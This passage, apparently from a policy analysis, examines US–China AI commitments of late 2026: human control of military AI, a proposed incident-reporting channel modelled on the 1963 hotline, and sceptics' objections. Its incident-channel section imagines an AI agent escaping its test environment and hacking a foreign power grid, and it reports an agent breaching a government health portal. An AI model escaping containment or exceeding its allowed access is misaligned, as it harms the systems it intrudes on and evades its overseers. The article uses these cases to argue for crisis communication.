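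Bessent made the most specific claim on 20 November, again on CNBC. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two versions of it: that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved.

These are very different promises. If a commander orders an attack on an air base and software then chooses each target, the order satisfies the second version. The first would require a person to take part in every choice, which would restrict weapons that both countries are interested in. Even then, an officer with three seconds to press "approve" would be involved without deciding very much.

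Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, argued in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that unless governments define which decisions must stay with people, commanders under wartime pressure may come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. VOA also reported that no written statement released after the talks included the military agreement. Xi's reported words about human control are consistent with the agreement, but they are broader and do not mention the military. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons was narrower, but it gave officials a clearer commitment to cite.

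It is also unclear whether the Dialogue met in Shenzhen as planned. The reports on the summit's results by Reuters, NPR and VOA do not mention a session. In early December the various promises stood roughly as follows:

| Promise | Who announced it | What the Chinese government confirmed | What exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol to keep powerful models from non-state actors | Bessent, May | A dialogue on AI, but no protocol | No published text |
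| Super Intelligence Dialogue | The White House, September | Yes | Talks in New York in September; no confirmed session since |
| Channel for AI incidents | The White House, September | Yes | Bessent and He can contact each other; no sign of a formal system |
| Exchange of methods for testing models before release | Bessent, November | Nothing specific | A plan |
| Humans involved in military decisions | Bessent, November | Xi's general call for human control of AI | A spoken account |
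| Joint guardrails | Trump, November | Greater cooperation on AI | No details |

### What an incident channel needs

Suppose an AI agent that an American company is testing escapes its test environment and starts breaking into a Chinese electricity company's computers. Chinese engineers would see an intrusion from American addresses, which might equally be the work of American military hackers. A quick message from Washington explaining the accident and how to block the agent could keep Beijing from retaliating.

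Nobody had explained in September which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would report, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The two governments would need to settle at least five things beforehand:

1. A definition of an incident. The two kinds of message under discussion in September would cover the escaped agent. They would not obviously cover a criminal who uses a model to attack a hospital, although people like that were the reason for Bessent's protocol in May.
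2. A threshold. AI agents misbehave often enough that reports of every case would bury the serious ones. Officials could set the threshold by effect, and report any uncontrolled system that enters the other country's power, telephone or military networks.
3. Contact points. When it is 3 p.m. in Washington in winter, it is 4 a.m. in Beijing, so both sides need people on duty all night. Bessent and He can reach their presidents, but their expertise is in economic policy, and they would need technical staff to tell them what an agent was doing. The arrangement also has to survive either man leaving office.
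4. A deadline. An incomplete warning within an hour or two would be worth more than a full report the next month. The company would have to tell its own government even sooner. When an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health portal in June 2026, the Australian government did not find out until September, according to the magazine Information Age, and Australia is an American ally.
5. Protection for secrets. The sender would not want to reveal how the model worked or how its intelligence agencies had noticed the problem. It could limit the report to the effects, the addresses involved and advice on stopping the agent. The receiver would have to promise not to use the report as grounds for sanctions, or the sender might prefer to keep quiet.

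A government that had attacked deliberately might use even a well-designed channel to falsely blame a runaway AI agent. The receiving government could ask for a commitment it can check, such as a time by which the intrusion will stop. Stopping on time would not prove the intrusion was an accident, because a deliberate attacker can stop too, but it would limit the damage.

If the two governments agreed on a definition, threshold and deadline for reporting, and required their developers to follow them, they would have a shared safety standard. Reporting rules may be easier to agree on than limits on how capable a model can be. Neither companies nor governments would have to slow down to comply.

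### The 1963 hotline

Some people have compared the planned channel to the Cold War's "red telephone", which was really a pair of teleprinter links. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between the American and Soviet leaders took hours to arrive. The following June, the two governments signed a memorandum that specified the cable route, a backup radio link and the equipment at each end. Each side wrote in its own language, and operators tested the line every hour. They encrypted messages with a commercially available machine, so neither side had to reveal its own secret methods.

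The line proved useful in the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, President Johnson told Moscow over it that American aircraft were flying to the scene only to investigate. His message resembled the second kind that American and Chinese officials discussed in 2026, which would explain something that might look like an attack.

The memorandum did not define an emergency, and the leaders managed without a definition because they could recognise the approach of war. The two governments promised only in 1971 to notify each other immediately of accidental or unexplained incidents that might involve a nuclear explosion and risk a war. An AI incident could begin in a company's laboratory without either president hearing of it. Officials would therefore need a definition from the start, so that people far below the presidents would know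 when to call.

American and Soviet technicians had their hotline working about ten weeks after the agreement was signed. Ten weeks after the White House announced the AI channel, in early December 2026, there was no public sign that it was working. Technology is hardly the obstacle now, since Bessent could simply telephone He. Deciding who may send what, and persuading them to send it, takes time.

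A hotline also depends on the other side answering. The American and Chinese militaries already had a telephone link in February 2023, but China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina. A channel that officials use for routine business might work better in a crisis, because refusing a call would be more noticeable. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) takes a habit of talking as its starting point.

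### The sceptics' case

Much of the evidence for doubting the talks came from Trump's own statements. After the September summit, he said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that China wanted to stop American progress. He said he was "not looking to open it up" to China because the United States was ahead by at least a year, and perhaps two. Most tests of public models show a lead of four to eight months. In Shenzhen, he told other leaders that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). When he announced the joint guardrails the next day, he added, "Whoever wins SI wins," according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

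These remarks leave room for some cooperation. A government that opposes global regulation can still make a deal with one other government, and it can report an escaped agent without slowing down or giving away a model. Trump's refusal to share is a bigger problem for Bessent's plan to exchange testing methods. The most sensitive tests have to stay secret, and American developers would not want to show Chinese officials how their models fail. The two sides could begin with public methods, but their researchers would learn little that they can't already read.

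Bessent's reasons for talking were also competitive. In May he said that he did not think there would be any talks if China were ahead, and that the United States would write its own best practices and values into the protocol and then "roll those out to the world". According to Asia Times (2026), state media and commentators in Beijing thought Washington had asked for talks because it feared that China was gaining the advantage. Each side could tell its own public that the other had agreed to talk out of weakness. Triolo wrote in the DigiChina forum that Mythos had sharpened concerns in both capitals. Those concerns would be reason enough to talk even if neither side was losing.

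American senators did not split neatly along party lines over the talks. Semafor quotes Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, who doubted that China was a trustworthy partner and thought the talks would probably lead to theft of intellectual property. James Lankford, a Republican, wanted the two leading AI countries to agree on some limits. Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, was open to talks but wanted details first. Blumenthal's objection is serious for an exchange of testing methods but much weaker for a channel that carries only short warnings.

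Another objection is that the negotiators were pursuing two policies at once. The Los Angeles Times reported that Bessent had spent months pushing for the November chip rule and won that argument hours before leaving for Asia. Cui Fan, a trade economist in Beijing, thought the United States wanted to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. That is probably right, but it would not have ruled out an agreement on incidents, since the American and Soviet governments kept building missiles after they installed their hotline.

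### Whether small steps build standards

Supporters of the talks place their hopes in regular contact between officials. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told CBS News that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability last beyond the two presidents' personal relationship. Officials who meet regularly could agree first on what counts as an incident, then on how to report one, and later perhaps on tests that would catch such problems before release.

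The Dialogue's slow start does not count heavily against it. The Board of Trade took six months to go from charter to first meeting, even though governments do not usually leave tariffs until last. But the board has a specific task, arranging tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction, while the Dialogue has only a mandate to exchange views. The Geneva talks of 2024 had much the same mandate and led to no regular meetings.

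The case for small steps is much stronger for the incident channel than for common testing standards. Both governments have confirmed the channel in writing, both would benefit from avoiding a mistaken retaliation, and it could be useful even if they never agreed on anything else. The only support for common tests so far is Bessent's stated expectation. American and Chinese officials would have to choose laboratories to run them and decide which results to share, and they have not announced either decision.

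### The December G20 summit

Trump and Xi have another chance to settle some of these issues at the G20 summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026. Trump expects to meet Xi there, according to Dnews' *Ο Τραμπ δεν αναμένει τον Πούτιν στη Σύνοδο των G20 στη Φλόριντα*, which carries an Associated Press report. He told Fox News that Xi was coming, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). The meeting would be their fourth since May.

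An agreement on AI is less likely at the wider summit. Sources quoted in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) said in July that the United States had hollowed out the G20 agenda and saw the event as a setting for the two presidents. Naming the officials who will staff the incident channel, or successfully sending a test message, would be better evidence of progress than another promise of guardrails. But the trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, so the presidents may spend most of their time on tariffs and minerals.
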